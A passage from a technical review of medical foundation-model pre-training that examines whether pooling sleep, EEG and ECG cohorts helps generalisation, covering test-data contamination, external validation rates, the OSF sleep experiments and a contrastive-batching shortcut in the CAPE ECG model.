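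A gap between one pooled encoder and one single-source encoder could therefore be due to chance. But the overlap in neighbours was not significantly related to accuracy, so these figures do not show how much scores vary between runs. Researchers need to repeat the pre-training with several seeds to measure that variation. Repeating only the head's training takes less compute but misses the variation from pre-training. When labels are few, the choice of labelled patients also affects scores, and *Evaluating the fairness of task-adaptive pretraining on unlabeled test data* (2024) recommends training on several independent samples of labelled patients.

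Testing on one held-out cohort is also not enough. Across the seven seizure datasets that Kontras and colleagues used, three encoders each scored highest on at least one dataset, and the highest score ranged from about 0.50 to 0.74. The untrained network averaged 0.44, and most pre-trained encoders averaged within about 0.05 of it. Without the untrained network for comparison, a reader might credit pre-training with performance that came from the head and the labels it was trained on.

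### Test data in the pre-training corpus

Designs (a) and (c) require the target to be absent from pre-training, which is hard to guarantee with public data because developers use the same few datasets for training and testing. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) added tasks from other sources because five of its six models had been pre-trained partly on recordings from the same hospital archive that supplied some of its tests. Sometimes only the developer can check for overlap. *UltraBench 2* (2026) leaves three ultrasound models out of its table of overlaps because their developers do not list the public datasets they used.

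The harm is clearest when a model has been trained on the test patients together with the answers. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) examined models that answer questions about pathology slides. One model's training set contained 92.3% of the patients in one benchmark and all of those in another. On the first benchmark, the model scored 3 to 8 percentage points higher for patients it had seen than for those it had not, but there were few unseen patients. For questions about microscopic detail, it scored 71.8% for seen patients and 64.3% for unseen ones. The lower score represents nine correct answers out of 14, so one more correct answer would have almost closed the gap.

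Exposure to test data without labels may matter less. *Evaluating the fairness of task-adaptive pretraining on unlabeled test data* found no consistent bias from pre-training language models on a test set's unlabelled text rather than on independent text for the same task, though pre-training on either often improved results. If medical data behave similarly, removing the test patients from a pre-training corpus will make little difference while other patients from the same hospital remain.

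A common precaution is to remove only the test patients from the pre-training data. This allows a sound test on new patients, but not on an unseen cohort. *SemPSG* (2026) uses the same two sleep cohorts for pre-training and testing, with different people at each stage. According to *NOMAD-EEG* (2026), the developers of REVE, an EEG model, removed the recordings of two test sets but kept others from the same hospital archive. Zhang and colleagues found a pathology benchmark that shares no patients with its training set, but whose test patients all come from hospitals that supplied training data.

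*NeurDuo-EEG* (2026) separates corpus overlap, in which the test dataset itself was in the pre-training data, from domain overlap, in which a different dataset of the same kind was. In one case of corpus overlap, developers had trained a released encoder on seizure labels from 20 cases in a dataset now used for testing. *NeurDuo-EEG* treats domain overlap as an ordinary benefit of pre-training, which is reasonable when ranking released models. A study of pooling still needs to record domain overlap, to separate the effect of pre-training on data similar to the test set from the effect of pre-training on varied data.

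Automatic detection of contamination cannot yet replace a full list of training data. Xu, Wu and Ryu (2026), in *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision–Language Benchmarks*, searched 1.85 million published medical figures for near-copies of benchmark images. For one benchmark, the search flagged 19.8% of the images with one image encoder and 4.2% with another. When the researchers inspected the 20 images the stricter search flagged, nearly all the matches showed the same view of a different patient. Two other methods, which look for answers that are suspiciously easy for a model, also flagged a non-medical model that could not plausibly have been trained on the benchmark.

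A dataset's release date is more reliable evidence of whether a model has seen it. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues found four of the large public datasets listed as pre-training data in the documentation of two chest X-ray models. Only one of the chest X-ray datasets in their study, TAIX-Ray, was released after every model they compared.

### How often researchers test on outside data

Many studies of medical AI never test their models on an independent dataset, so these distinctions do not apply to them. In *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis*, Brak, Kaymakcioglu and colleagues (2026) found that 40 of 213 studies (18.8%) ran such a test, known as external validation. Another 166 tested only on data from the dataset used for training, and seven did not report how they validated their models.

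The share of studies with external testing varies by field, and the reviews define external testing differently. *Deep learning and hybrid architectures for atypical and complex bone fracture diagnosis* found it in 11 of 40 studies, and *Artificial Intelligence Algorithms for Early Detection and Risk Stratification*, which covers type 2 diabetes, found it in 11 of 47. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* found it in 21 of 169. Of those 21, 17 tested at another place or institution and four used an independent external cohort. The shares were lowest in *Smart Devices and Multimodal Systems for Mental Health Monitoring* (3 of 44) and *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging* (2 of 61).

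Even these counts include some easy tests. Most of the 40 brain tumour studies trained a model on one public benchmark and tested it on another. Brak and colleagues give the example of training on the 2020 edition of a tumour challenge and testing on the 2021 edition. They found few studies that had tested a model on clinical data from several independent hospitals.

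## A controlled test on sleep recordings

Sleep research has produced one of the few experiments that compare pooled with single-source pre-training while keeping the method fixed. A sleep study, or polysomnogram, records brain activity, eye movements, breathing, heart rhythm and muscle tension through the night, and technicians score it in 30-second segments. In *OSF*, Shuai and colleagues pre-trained the same encoder once on a single cohort and once on five, then tested both versions on a cohort left out of both pre-training sets. The pooled version generalised better. They attribute this to more diverse data, but the pool was also nearly twice as large as the single cohort, and size alone could account for much of the gain.

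### Nine cohorts and twelve channels

The experiment uses SleepBench, a collection of 21,482 nights (166,500 hours) of recordings that Shuai and colleagues assembled from nine public cohorts. They used five cohorts for pre-training and held out four for testing. The held-out cohorts also have training segments, which they used only to train prediction heads.

| Cohort | Participants | Use | Training nights | Training segments |
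|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHHS | Adults in a heart study | Pre-training | 6,663 | 5.92 million |
| NCHSDB | Patients of a children's hospital | Pre-training | 3,094 | 2.89 million |
| WSC | Adults in Wisconsin | Pre-training | 1,397 | 1.27 million |
| CCSHS | Children in Cleveland | Pre-training | 403 | 0.43 million |
| CFS | Families in Cleveland | Pre-training | 269 | 0.26 million |
| MROS | Older men | Held out | 3,101 | 3.01 million |
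| MESA | Adults of several ethnic groups | Held out | 1,367 | 1.31 million |
| CHAT | Children with sleep apnoea | Held out | 531 | 0.56 million |
| SOF | Older women | Held out | 361 | 0.34 million |

Sleep laboratories do not all record the same signals, so Shuai and colleagues chose 12 channels that most of the cohorts share. Four record brain and eye activity, four measure breathing (belts around the chest and abdomen, nasal pressure and snoring), one is an electrocardiogram, and three measure muscle activity in the chin and legs. If a recording lacks a channel, the program fills that channel with zeros.

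Before any training, Shuai and colleagues removed some of the acquisition differences with per-night normalisation, which subtracts each channel's mean for that night and divides by its standard deviation. An amplifier that doubles every voltage then produces the same numbers as one that does not. They also cut off values more than six standard deviations from the mean. They compared this with min-max scaling, which stretches each signal between its lowest and highest values and so lets one extreme artefact compress everything else. Per-night normalisation raised AUROC (multiplied by 100 in this section, so 50 is guessing) on MROS from 95.8 to 97.3 for sleep staging and from 77.1 to 77.7 for hypopnea, or shallow breathing. These gains are comparable to those from pooling described below, so a pool without such preprocessing might have performed quite differently.

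### Channel masking

OSF is a version of the self-distillation method DINO that creates its views of an input by masking instead of cropping. It first blanks a random half of the 12 channels, then blanks a continuous stretch of 30% to 60% of the time in the remaining channels. One view may have brain signals and no breathing, and the other the reverse. To match the two views, the encoder has to find features that it can infer from many different sets of channels.

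To test this step, they pre-trained with each type of masking separately, using both DINO and SimCLR, the contrastive method. The results below are for MROS and use a linear head on a frozen encoder.

| Method | What is masked | Sleep staging | Hypopnea |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | Time | 81.4 | 58.4 |
| SimCLR | Channels | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| SimCLR | Both | 96.7 | 75.6 |
| DINO | Time | 93.6 | 72.7 |
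| DINO | Channels | 96.4 | 77.1 |
| DINO | Both | 97.3 | 77.7 |

SimCLR probably did poorly with time masking because both views keep every channel, so the encoder can match them on some quirk of a single sensor. Channel masking prevents this for any channel that is missing from one view. Half the channels is about the right amount to mask. With DINO, masking 10% lowered staging to 95.9, and masking 90% lowered it to 95.3. Masked reconstruction did well without channel masking, at 96.5 for staging and 77.6 for hypopnea, presumably because it does not match views.

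Channel masking may have a further benefit when cohorts are pooled. If one cohort never recorded snoring, its snoring channel is always zero, and the zeros reveal where a recording came from. Randomly blanking channels makes those zeros a less reliable clue. Shuai and colleagues did not test this directly, since they did not compare pooled and single-source versions of DINO without channel masking.

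Shuai and colleagues tested what happens when channels are missing at the time of use. On SHHS, removing the brain and eye channels lowered OSF's staging score from 97.5 to 85.2. SleepFM, an earlier sleep model that divides the channels into groups and trains each group's embedding to match those of the others from the same moment, scored 86.7 in this test. OSF was therefore not more robust in every case, although they describe it as consistently better. On MROS, OSF detected hypopnea better from the breathing channels alone (81.0) than from all 12 (77.7). The effect of missing channels therefore depends on whether they matter for the task, and a cohort with fewer channels is not always harder.

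### One cohort against five

For the central comparison, Shuai and colleagues pre-trained OSF on SHHS alone and on all five pre-training cohorts, using 1%, 10% or 100% of each corpus. They froze each encoder and trained linear heads on labels from MROS. The tasks were to identify the sleep stage and detect arousals (brief awakenings), hypopneas and drops in blood oxygen.

| Share of corpus | Pre-training data | Sleep staging | Arousal | Hypopnea | Oxygen desaturation |
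|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | SHHS | 88.9 | 75.4 | 63.5 | 74.5 |
| 1% | Five cohorts | 90.5 | 77.6 | 66.8 | 76.4 |
| 10% | SHHS | 94.8 | 84.7 | 71.3 | 78.1 |
| 10% | Five cohorts | 96.1 | 88.4 | 73.9 | 79.8 |
| 100% | SHHS | 97.0 | 92.1 | 75.9 | 80.8 |
| 100% | Five cohorts | 97.3 | 92.8 | 77.7 | 81.5 |

Pooled pre-training scored higher in all 12 comparisons. Its lead at full size was between 0.3 and 1.8 points, which is small compared with the effects of some other choices in the same study. Enlarging the pooled encoder from about 1 million to 85 million parameters raised the hypopnea score on MROS by 7 points, and adding channel masking to DINO raised it by 5.

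On new patients from SHHS itself, the pooled encoder's advantage disappeared as the corpus grew. With 10% of the data, it led by 0.5 to 1.7 points. With all the data, the two encoders tied on staging, and the pooled encoder was 0.1 points lower on arousal and desaturation and 0.3 points lower on hypopnea. The full pool contains every SHHS training segment plus 4.85 million from other cohorts, but the extra segments did not improve results for SHHS patients. This fits the theoretical result that outside data lose their value once there are enough data from the target, although that result concerns labelled examples.

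Shuai and colleagues write that pooling gives better results on every task at every percentage of the data. Their SHHS results with all the data contradict this, as do some results for SleepFM, which they retrained in the same way. On MROS, pooling lowered SleepFM's score by 0.8 points for hypopnea and 0.5 for desaturation with 1% of the data, and by 0.1 for desaturation with 10%. SleepFM had similar small losses on SHHS. With all the data, pooling raised SleepFM's scores on all four tasks in both cohorts, by 0.4 to 1.3 points.

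### More data or more varied data?

At every percentage, the pooled encoder learned from 1.8 times as many segments as the SHHS encoder, because the full pool has 10.77 million segments and SHHS has 5.92 million. Shuai and colleagues did not train an encoder on a pool cut down to the size of SHHS, which would have removed this difference. Their results allow a rough substitute for that test, since they also show how much the SHHS encoder gains from more SHHS data.

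Suppose that scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of corpus size, and that a tenfold increase in SHHS data raises a score by g points. Then 1.8 times as much data should raise it by

g × log₁₀(10.77 / 5.92) = 0.26g

For example, going from 10% to 100% of SHHS raised the hypopnea score on MROS by 4.6 points, so using 1.8 times as much SHHS data as the 10% corpus should add about 1.2. The pool's actual lead at 10% was 2.6, so size explains less than half of it. The next table gives the pool's lead on MROS for each task and corpus size, with the lead predicted from size in brackets. The predictions are this reference's own calculations.

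| Share of corpus | Sleep staging | Arousal | Hypopnea | Oxygen desaturation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 (1.5) | 2.2 (2.4) | 3.3 (2.0) | 1.9 (0.9) |
| 10% | 1.3 (0.6) | 3.7 (1.9) | 2.6 (1.2) | 1.7 (0.7) |
| 100% | 0.3 (0.6) | 0.7 (1.9) | 1.8 (1.2) | 0.7 (0.7) |

At 10%, the pool's lead on all four tasks is about twice what would be expected from size alone, which is the best evidence in the study that variety helps. At 100%, size alone could explain the lead on staging, arousal and desaturation, and only on hypopnea is the lead clearly larger than size would explain. The results at 1% fall in between.

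The figures for 100% are the least certain, because they extend the SHHS curve beyond its last point. The curve was already flattening, so extending it in a straight line may overestimate the effect of corpus size. If the flattening continued at the same rate, the leads expected from size would be 0.3 for staging, 1.7 for arousal, 0.8 for hypopnea and 0.6 for desaturation, which hardly changes the conclusion. Training time is a smaller concern, which arises because each run made up to 30 passes through its corpus, so larger corpora also brought more updates to the encoder. But this is true of the SHHS curve as well, so the calculation reflects the combined effect of data and training time.

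The same calculation for SleepFM gives a less consistent pattern. At 10%, the pool's lead exceeds the prediction for staging and arousal and falls short for the two breathing-related tasks. At 100%, the pattern reverses. On the largest corpus, both methods gain more than predicted from size only for hypopnea at full size, and SleepFM's excess there is just 0.3 points.

The third possible explanation is that some of the added data resemble the target cohort, MROS. Most of the added data seem a poor match, since 60% of the added segments come from a children's hospital and MROS consists of older men. But the Wisconsin cohort contributed 1.27 million segments from adults, and these may account for most of the effect. Pre-training on the pool with one cohort removed at a time would test this.

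The comparison also included only one single-source cohort, SHHS, and one unseen target, MROS, although three more held-out cohorts were available. Shuai and colleagues used frozen encoders throughout, so the results don't show whether the lead would remain after fine-tuning. The test also used labels from MROS, so it gives little evidence about performance at a hospital with no labels of its own.

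It is also hard to tell how much of a 0.3-point lead is due to chance. For the full pooled encoder on MROS, Shuai and colleagues report confidence intervals ranging from ±0.04 points for staging to ±0.19 for hypopnea. The intervals would be about this narrow if the 372,000 test segments were independent, but the segments come from 381 nights, and those from the same sleeper resemble each other. The intervals also leave out variation between pre-training runs.

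### Other sleep studies

A later study, *SleepXA* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2026), does include a size-matched pool. It compared three pre-training corpora: SHHS alone, a mixture of SHHS, MESA and CFS with the same number of participants, and all the data from those three cohorts. It tested the frozen encoders on the Wisconsin cohort, which was in none of the corpora, after training the heads on 45 to 899 labelled Wisconsin participants.

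The best pre-training set depended on the task. For sleep staging, the full pool was best at every number of labels. Its advantage over the matched pool came from more data, since both contain the same three cohorts. For estimating how often a sleeper's breathing is interrupted, and for grading sleep apnoea, the matched pool was often the best of the three sets when labels were scarce, though the full pool caught up as labels increased. The matched pool's results are evidence that variety helps, because it had no more participants than SHHS alone and probably fewer nights, as many SHHS participants were recorded twice.

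This is weaker evidence about label-free pre-training on one cohort because Chen and colleagues used sleep-stage labels during pre-training and started from existing encoders for brain and heart signals. One of those encoders had been trained on 20 EEG datasets and the other on heart recordings from about 1.7 million people, so even their SHHS-only model had already benefited from pooled data of another kind. They trained the heads with five random seeds but used one encoder per corpus.

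The newest sleep models are pre-trained on much larger pools, but they are not compared with models pre-trained on a single source. *SemPSG* pre-trains on nine cohorts and keeps CFS as an external test. In *Learning transferable human physiology from two million hours of sleep with SleepFM-2*, Thapa, Sun and colleagues (2026) pre-trained SleepFM's successor on 235,865 recordings from 24 cohorts. They used it to predict 939 future diagnoses at Stanford, which contributed to pre-training, and in a Harvard cohort, which did not. They measured accuracy by the C-index, which is similar to AUROC but accounts for when each patient falls ill.

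The new model raised the average C-index over the original SleepFM from 0.709 to 0.721 at Stanford and from 0.676 to 0.706 at Harvard. The larger gain at Harvard, the unseen health system, is consistent with a benefit from the wider pool, but Thapa and colleagues also redesigned the model. When they changed only the design and kept the corpus fixed, the average C-index for seven selected conditions rose from 0.752 to 0.799, so the redesign may explain much of the improvement. They also trained separate heads at Stanford and Harvard, so the results bear only on whether the encoder generalises.

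*A Systematic Evaluation of Self-Supervised Learning for Label-Efficient Sleep Staging* (2025) compared encoders for wearable EEG devices pre-trained on BOAS, the dataset used for testing, with encoders pre-trained on an equivalent proportion of HOGAR, which covers a different population and different recording conditions. With labels for 7.5% of the BOAS recordings, pre-training with SimCLR improved accuracy by 8.9% using BOAS and by 9.98% using HOGAR. Resemblance to the target may therefore matter less in sleep data than the theory suggests. However, each encoder was pre-trained on a single source, so the comparison does not show the effect of mixing them.

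Existing sleep recordings would allow a large, size-matched comparison of single-source and pooled pre-training. *Stanford Sleep Bench* (2025), which compares pre-training methods, uses 163,000 hours of recordings from Stanford. SleepBench is almost exactly the same size but pools nine sources. Researchers could pre-train the same encoder on equal amounts of each and test both versions on a cohort outside the two collections.

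### EEG pre-training on mixed datasets

Researchers have also studied this question using EEG recorded outside sleep studies, where the data vary more. These datasets differ in the number of electrodes and in what participants were doing, from lying in a hospital bed to imagining hand movements.

In *PRISM*, Lahiri, Runwal and colleagues (2026) report the closest experiment to OSF. They pre-trained one masked autoencoder on two collections mostly from North America and Europe, and another of the same design on those collections plus 4,170 hours from 9,663 patients in South Asia. With frozen encoders, the model trained on the narrower corpus did better on four of six benchmark tasks. After fine-tuning, the model trained on the wider corpus matched or beat it on five. They interpret this as a trade-off in which varied data produce features that are less useful before fine-tuning but easier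 to adapt.

That interpretation relies on counting the tasks on which each corpus did better. In the frozen tests, pre-training on the narrower corpus scored higher on four tasks, by 0.3 to 2.1 points of balanced accuracy (the average of the per-class accuracies). Pre-training on the wider corpus scored higher on the other two, by 2.6 and 7.3 points, and averaged 0.9 points higher across all six. The largest difference was on a mental arithmetic dataset of only 36 people. One of the six benchmarks, on imagined movement, was also part of both pre-training corpora, so it does not test generalisation to an unseen cohort.

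The most striking result is on a new task, telling epilepsy from conditions that resemble it. The wider corpus raised balanced accuracy from 48.4% to 60.7%, but there were only 20 test patients, so the 12.3-point gap corresponds to two or three people. The patients also came from Indian hospitals that used Natus EEG machines, and some of the added South Asian recordings were made on Natus machines too. Similarity to the test data is therefore at least as plausible an explanation for the gain as the variety of the corpus. The wider corpus was also larger, which could also explain the gain.

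Benchmarks of released models appear to provide stronger evidence for variety. *OmniEEG-Bench* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) ranked ten EEG models on 54 datasets. Models pre-trained on more datasets tended to rank better, with a median correlation of −0.27 between the number of datasets and the rank (a lower rank is better). The number of participants and the hours of data were more weakly associated with rank. This is consistent with variety mattering more than size, but the comparison cannot establish it because the ten models also differ in design. Year of publication had the strongest correlation with rank, and Lu and colleagues suggest that newer models benefit from greater size and better designs as well as richer data. Lahiri and colleagues argue that such comparisons cannot isolate the effect of the number of datasets. On most tasks, their own model, trained on three collections,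 matched or beat one trained on 92 datasets.

Model rankings can also depend on how a benchmark adapts the encoders. In OmniEEG-Bench, two of the top three models after fine-tuning were not in the top three with frozen encoders. *LaBraM at Scale* (2026) likewise found that a better score with a frozen encoder did not guarantee a better one after fine-tuning. It also reports gains from larger EEG collections and larger encoders. These gains agree with OSF's findings on scale but do not isolate the effect of variety.

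Two studies agree with OSF's finding that extra pre-training data help more on recordings from outside the pre-training datasets. *Taming foundation model with invariance-oriented pre-training for broad-spectrum EEG analysis* (2026) pre-trained on increasing shares of one mixed corpus. Extra data helped most on test recordings that differed from the corpus and less on a dataset recorded with the same clinical electrode layout. *EEG-FM-Audit* (2026) compared large-scale pre-training with pre-training on the target dataset alone. When the target dataset was large, pre-training on it alone was enough for some models, but when it was small, every model did worse without the larger corpus. This resembles the results on SHHS, where adding other cohorts helped at 1% and 10% of the data but not at 100%.

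The choice of data to pool may also matter. *Cross-Modal Epileptic Signal Harmonization* (2025) found that pre-training on both scalp EEG and recordings from electrodes inside the skull worked better than using either alone, though the combined corpus was also larger. *Multi-dataset Joint Pre-training of Emotional EEG Enables Generalizable Affective Computing* (2025) argues for narrower pools, on the grounds that mixing datasets recorded for unrelated tasks dilutes the useful signal. Its model, pre-trained on several emotion datasets, recognised emotions in new datasets better than general EEG models did, but those models also differed in design, so the result is only suggestive. Sleep cohorts may be easier to pool than EEG datasets in general, because every participant is doing the same thing and every laboratory scores much the same events. But results can vary even among clinical recordings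 made for a common purpose, and an experiment on electrocardiograms seems at first to contradict OSF.

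## A controlled test on electrocardiograms

In the sleep experiment, a pooled encoder did better than a single-source one on an unseen cohort. Khattak and colleagues ran a larger experiment on electrocardiograms (ECGs). Their pooled encoder beat four single-source encoders when each cohort supplied its own labels for training the prediction head, but it failed badly when a head trained on Boston labels was applied to cohorts from Brazil and Shanghai. Both of those cohorts were in the pre-training pool, so the failure is poor evidence about unseen cohorts, but it reveals a weakness in a common way of pooling data.

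### Four cohorts and same-patient pairs

The pool contains 5.2 million ECGs from four cohorts on three continents.

| Cohort | Type of care | Patients | ECGs | ECGs per patient | Mean age | Five-year mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | Secondary | 127,041 | 1.11 million | 8.7 | 64 | 35% |
| Nashville | Secondary | 252,294 | 1.41 million | 5.6 | 60 | 32% |
| Shanghai | Primary | 420,956 | 1.56 million | 3.7 | 54 | Not available |
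| Brazil | Primary | 424,577 | 1.12 million | 2.6 | 57 | 16% |

Two more cohorts served only for testing: UK Biobank, and PTB-XL, a public German collection of 21,799 hospital ECGs.

The model, CAPE, uses contrastive learning. Following *Patient contrastive learning* (Diamant, Reinertsen and colleagues, 2022), it forms each positive pair from two different ECGs of the same patient, whereas SimCLR uses two altered copies of one recording. Pre-training can therefore use only patients with at least two ECGs. After pairing the recordings, CAPE crops them and blanks parts of them at random. Each batch holds two recordings from each of 512 patients, so every recording has one positive partner and 1,022 negatives.

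Khattak and colleagues tried to remove differences in how the ECGs were recorded before training. They kept the same eight leads from every ECG, filtered out very low and very high frequencies and mains interference, and converted everything to 400 readings per second. Any differences the encoder later picked up were ones this standardisation had not removed.

### Heads trained in each cohort

They pre-trained five encoders, one on each cohort and one on the pool. For each encoder they then trained separate heads on 10,000 labelled ECGs from Boston, Brazil, Shanghai, UK Biobank and PTB-XL, and tested each head on other ECGs from the same cohort. The table gives the averages over the five test cohorts.

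| Pre-training data | Error in predicted age (years) | AUROC for sex |
|---|---|---|
| All four cohorts | 7.86 | 0.955 |
| Boston | 8.19 | 0.942 |
| Nashville | 8.20 | 0.942 |
| Shanghai | 8.23 | 0.924 |
| Brazil | 8.40 | 0.934 |

The pooled encoder came first in every test cohort, including UK Biobank and PTB-XL, which had contributed nothing to pre-training. This agrees with the sleep result, since in both experiments the unseen cohort supplied the labels for the head. The lead is modest, at a third of a year over the best single-source encoder. (The confidence interval printed for the pooled encoder's age error, 7.70 to 7.82, does not contain the mean of 7.86, so one of these figures must be wrong.)

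The comparison did not control for dataset size. The pool had 3.3 to 4.7 times as many ECGs as the single cohorts, and 2.9 to 9.6 times as many patients. Each run lasted 200 passes, and the length of a pass depended on the number of patients, so the pooled encoder also received almost ten times as many updates as the Boston encoder. More data and longer training could explain the pooled encoder's entire lead.

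Quantity was not all that mattered, however. The Boston encoder had the fewest patients and the fewest updates, yet it tied with Nashville for the best single-source result on sex, and its age error did not differ significantly from those of Nashville and Shanghai. Khattak and colleagues suggest that sicker patients have more varied ECGs, which give an encoder more to learn from. The number of ECGs per patient may also explain the result. CAPE draws a new random pair for each patient on every pass, so a patient with nine ECGs provides many different pairs. When Khattak and colleagues used the same pair throughout, the Boston encoder did worse on all the tasks they tried. Comparing the four cohorts cannot separate these two explanations, because the hospitals with the sickest patients also recorded the most ECGs per patient. But either would mean that a single hospital can supply useful variety.

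### A head trained only in Boston

A hospital without labels would have to use a head trained elsewhere. To test this, Khattak and colleagues trained heads on about 585,000 labelled Boston ECGs and applied them to the other cohorts without further adjustment. They compared two pooled encoders, one trained on mixed batches, drawn at random from all four cohorts, and the other on single-cohort batches, each drawn from one cohort.

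The September 2025 preprint covered age and sex. The published version, from September 2026, adds the clinical outcomes of death within five years and an ejection fraction below 40%, meaning the heart pumps out less than 40% of the blood in its main chamber with each beat.

| Task | Batches | Boston | Brazil | Shanghai | UK Biobank | PTB-XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age (error in years) | Mixed | 7.88 | 24.23 | 14.33 | 5.79 | 7.79 |
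| Age (error in years) | Single-cohort | 7.83 | 7.96 | 7.38 | 5.88 | 7.68 |
| Sex (AUROC) | Mixed | 0.939 | 0.600 | 0.659 | 0.974 | 0.937 |
| Sex (AUROC) | Single-cohort | 0.937 | 0.935 | 0.942 | 0.977 | 0.947 |
| Low ejection fraction (AUROC) | Mixed | 0.894 | – | 0.581 | 0.874 | – |
| Low ejection fraction (AUROC) | Single-cohort | 0.896 | – | 0.965 | 0.867 | – |
| Death within five years (AUROC) | Mixed | 0.793 | 0.650 | – | 0.662 | – |
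| Death within five years (AUROC) | Single-cohort | 0.792 | 0.819 | – | 0.676 | – |

With mixed batches, the Boston heads were close to useless for predicting age in Brazil and Shanghai. If ages in each cohort followed a bell curve, guessing the average age for everyone would give an error of about 15 years. The heads did no better than that in Shanghai and much worse in Brazil.

The heads' errors in Brazil also varied widely between training runs. Khattak and colleagues trained the head ten times on the same Boston data, and the 95% confidence interval for the average error in Brazil ran from about 18 to 30 years. That implies a standard deviation of roughly 8 years between runs, whereas the same heads had almost identical errors in Boston. The Brazilian ECGs probably had embeddings unlike any in the training data. The Boston data would not have determined what a head should predict for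 such embeddings, so its predictions would have depended on chance.

Maps of the embeddings support this. Khattak and colleagues used t-SNE, which places similar embeddings close together on a two-dimensional map. With mixed batches, the cohorts formed separate clusters, except for Boston and PTB-XL, which overlapped. They also measured the separation using maximum mean discrepancy, which is 0 when two groups have the same distribution and grows as they move apart. The discrepancy between cohorts was 0.089 for the encoder pre-trained on Boston alone, and pooling with mixed batches raised it to 0.398.

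The recording device seems to be a large part of the reason. The Brazilian ECGs came from two types of machine, and these formed two clusters with a discrepancy of 0.873. Ethnic groups within the Boston cohort hardly separated (0.007). The two machines' tracings look alike, but their frequency content differs slightly, with a small peak near 100 hertz in one machine's recordings. When Khattak and colleagues altered the recordings from one machine to match the other's frequencies, the clusters merged. When they swapped the frequencies of both machines, two clusters appeared again. This is stronger evidence than the maps alone because changing the suspected cause changed the clusters.

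### How mixed batches reward recognising the source

CAPE uses the same loss as SimCLR, known as InfoNCE. For one recording, the formula given earlier can be rearranged as

loss = log [ 1 + Σₖ exp((sₖ − s⁺)/τ) ]

where s⁺ is again the similarity to the positive partner, sₖ is the similarity to negative k, and CAPE sets the constant τ, known as the temperature, to 0.1. Only the gaps between s⁺ and each sₖ matter, however the encoder produces them.

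Suppose s⁺ is 0.9 and the only negative, from another hospital, has a similarity of 0.7. The loss is log(1 + e⁻²), or 0.127. Now suppose the encoder adds information about the recording device to its embeddings, which lowers the negative's similarity to 0.2. The loss falls to log(1 + e⁻⁷), or 0.001, although the encoder has learned nothing about either patient's heart. The drop is this steep because the temperature is low. At a temperature of 1, the two losses would be 0.60 and 0.40.

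The effect is just as clear in a full batch. If batches contain patients from each cohort in proportion to its size, a Boston recording has about 106 negatives from Boston and 916 from elsewhere. With every negative at a similarity of 0.7, the loss is 4.94. Lowering only the 916 outside negatives to 0.2 reduces it to 2.78. The shortcut also doesn't make positive pairs less similar, because both of a patient's ECGs come from the same cohort and, presumably, often from the same type of machine.

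Once the cohorts are far apart, negatives from other cohorts contribute almost nothing to the loss, which leaves only about 106 useful comparisons for each Boston recording. Contrastive learning generally works better with more negatives, so some of the benefit of pooling is lost.

This accounts for both of the pooled encoder's results. An encoder can place Brazilian recordings far from Boston ones and still arrange the patients within each cohort sensibly. A head trained on Brazilian labels then works well in Brazil, but one trained on Boston labels does not. Fine-tuning the encoder on Boston labels is unlikely to fix this, since it doesn't reward the encoder for bringing Brazilian recordings closer. When Khattak and colleagues tried it, scores improved overall, but the gap between the two pooled encoders remained in the outside cohorts.

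### Batches from one cohort at a time

With single-cohort batches, the encoder still learns from all four cohorts but does not need to distinguish between them. Every negative comes from the same cohort as the positive partner, so encoding the cohort would raise all the similarities by about the same amount. This would barely change the loss, which depends only on the differences between similarities. All 1,022 negatives also remain useful.

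The change reduced the age error from 24.2 to 8.0 years in Brazil and from 14.3 to 7.4 years in Shanghai. In Shanghai, the AUROC for low ejection fraction rose from 0.581 to 0.965. The discrepancy between cohorts fell to 0.029, lower than for the encoder pre-trained on Boston alone. Performance in Boston hardly changed.

Drawing each batch from a single cohort is practical because developers need to know only which cohort each recording came from, whereas matching frequency spectra works only after somebody has discovered that the spectra differ. But single-cohort batching addresses only differences between cohorts. A batch of Brazilian ECGs still mixes recordings from two types of machine, so the encoder can still use differences between the machines to tell patients apart. Developers who know which device made each recording could group batches by device instead.

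The shortcut depends on having negatives from other sources. OSF, the sleep model, learned by self-distillation, which has no negatives, so its training did not reward separating cohorts in this way. Models trained with other objectives may still store information about the source. In masked reconstruction, for example, the model has to reproduce a machine's noise. Khattak and colleagues tested only contrastive learning and call for experiments with other methods.

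### Seen and unseen cohorts

Khattak and colleagues conclude that combining cohorts in contrastive pre-training reduces generalisation to "out-of-distribution" data. But the two cohorts where the heads failed, Brazil and Shanghai, had both contributed more than a million ECGs to pre-training, so those results test design (b). Only UK Biobank and PTB-XL were new to both the encoder and the head.

On those two cohorts, the choice of batches made little difference. The age error averaged 6.79 years across the two with mixed batches and 6.78 with single-cohort batches. Single-cohort batches raised the AUROC for sex by 0.003 in UK Biobank and 0.010 in PTB-XL, and the AUROC for death in UK Biobank by 0.014. They made age prediction in UK Biobank slightly worse, and the small drop there for low ejection fraction was not significant. The abstract reports gains of 9% to 40% from the method. These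 figures appear to come from averages over all five test cohorts, in which case nearly all of the gain comes from Brazil and Shanghai.

We would expect this pattern from the mechanism. Training with mixed batches pushes Brazilian and Shanghai recordings away from Boston ones millions of times, but it never does this to UK Biobank or PTB-XL recordings, because they are not in the pool. PTB-XL overlapped with Boston on the map. UK Biobank formed its own cluster, yet the Boston heads worked well there, so a separate cluster does not always mean that a head will fail.

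A hospital that contributes unlabelled data to a shared encoder could therefore end up worse off than one that contributes nothing, if it then relies on a head trained elsewhere. Two cohorts are too few to establish this as a rule. Nashville would have been a useful third case because it was in the pool and, like Boston, is an American hospital with many sick patients. If the Boston heads had also failed on its recordings, that would suggest that being in the pool is enough to cause the failure. If they had not, a difference in equipment or patients would seem to be necessary as well. The published paper describes labelled data from Nashville, but the table of results for the Boston heads omits it.

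A more serious gap is that this table compares two ways of pooling and includes no single-source encoder. The experiment shows convincingly that careless contrastive pooling can split cohorts apart, but not that pooling harms performance on unseen cohorts. Showing that would require the errors of a Boston encoder with a Boston head in the same five cohorts. The Boston encoder's low discrepancy suggests that its heads would have transferred to Brazil much better than those of the encoder with mixed batches. Whether they would have matched those of the encoder with single-cohort batches is unknown, and that comparison matters most for deciding whether to pool.

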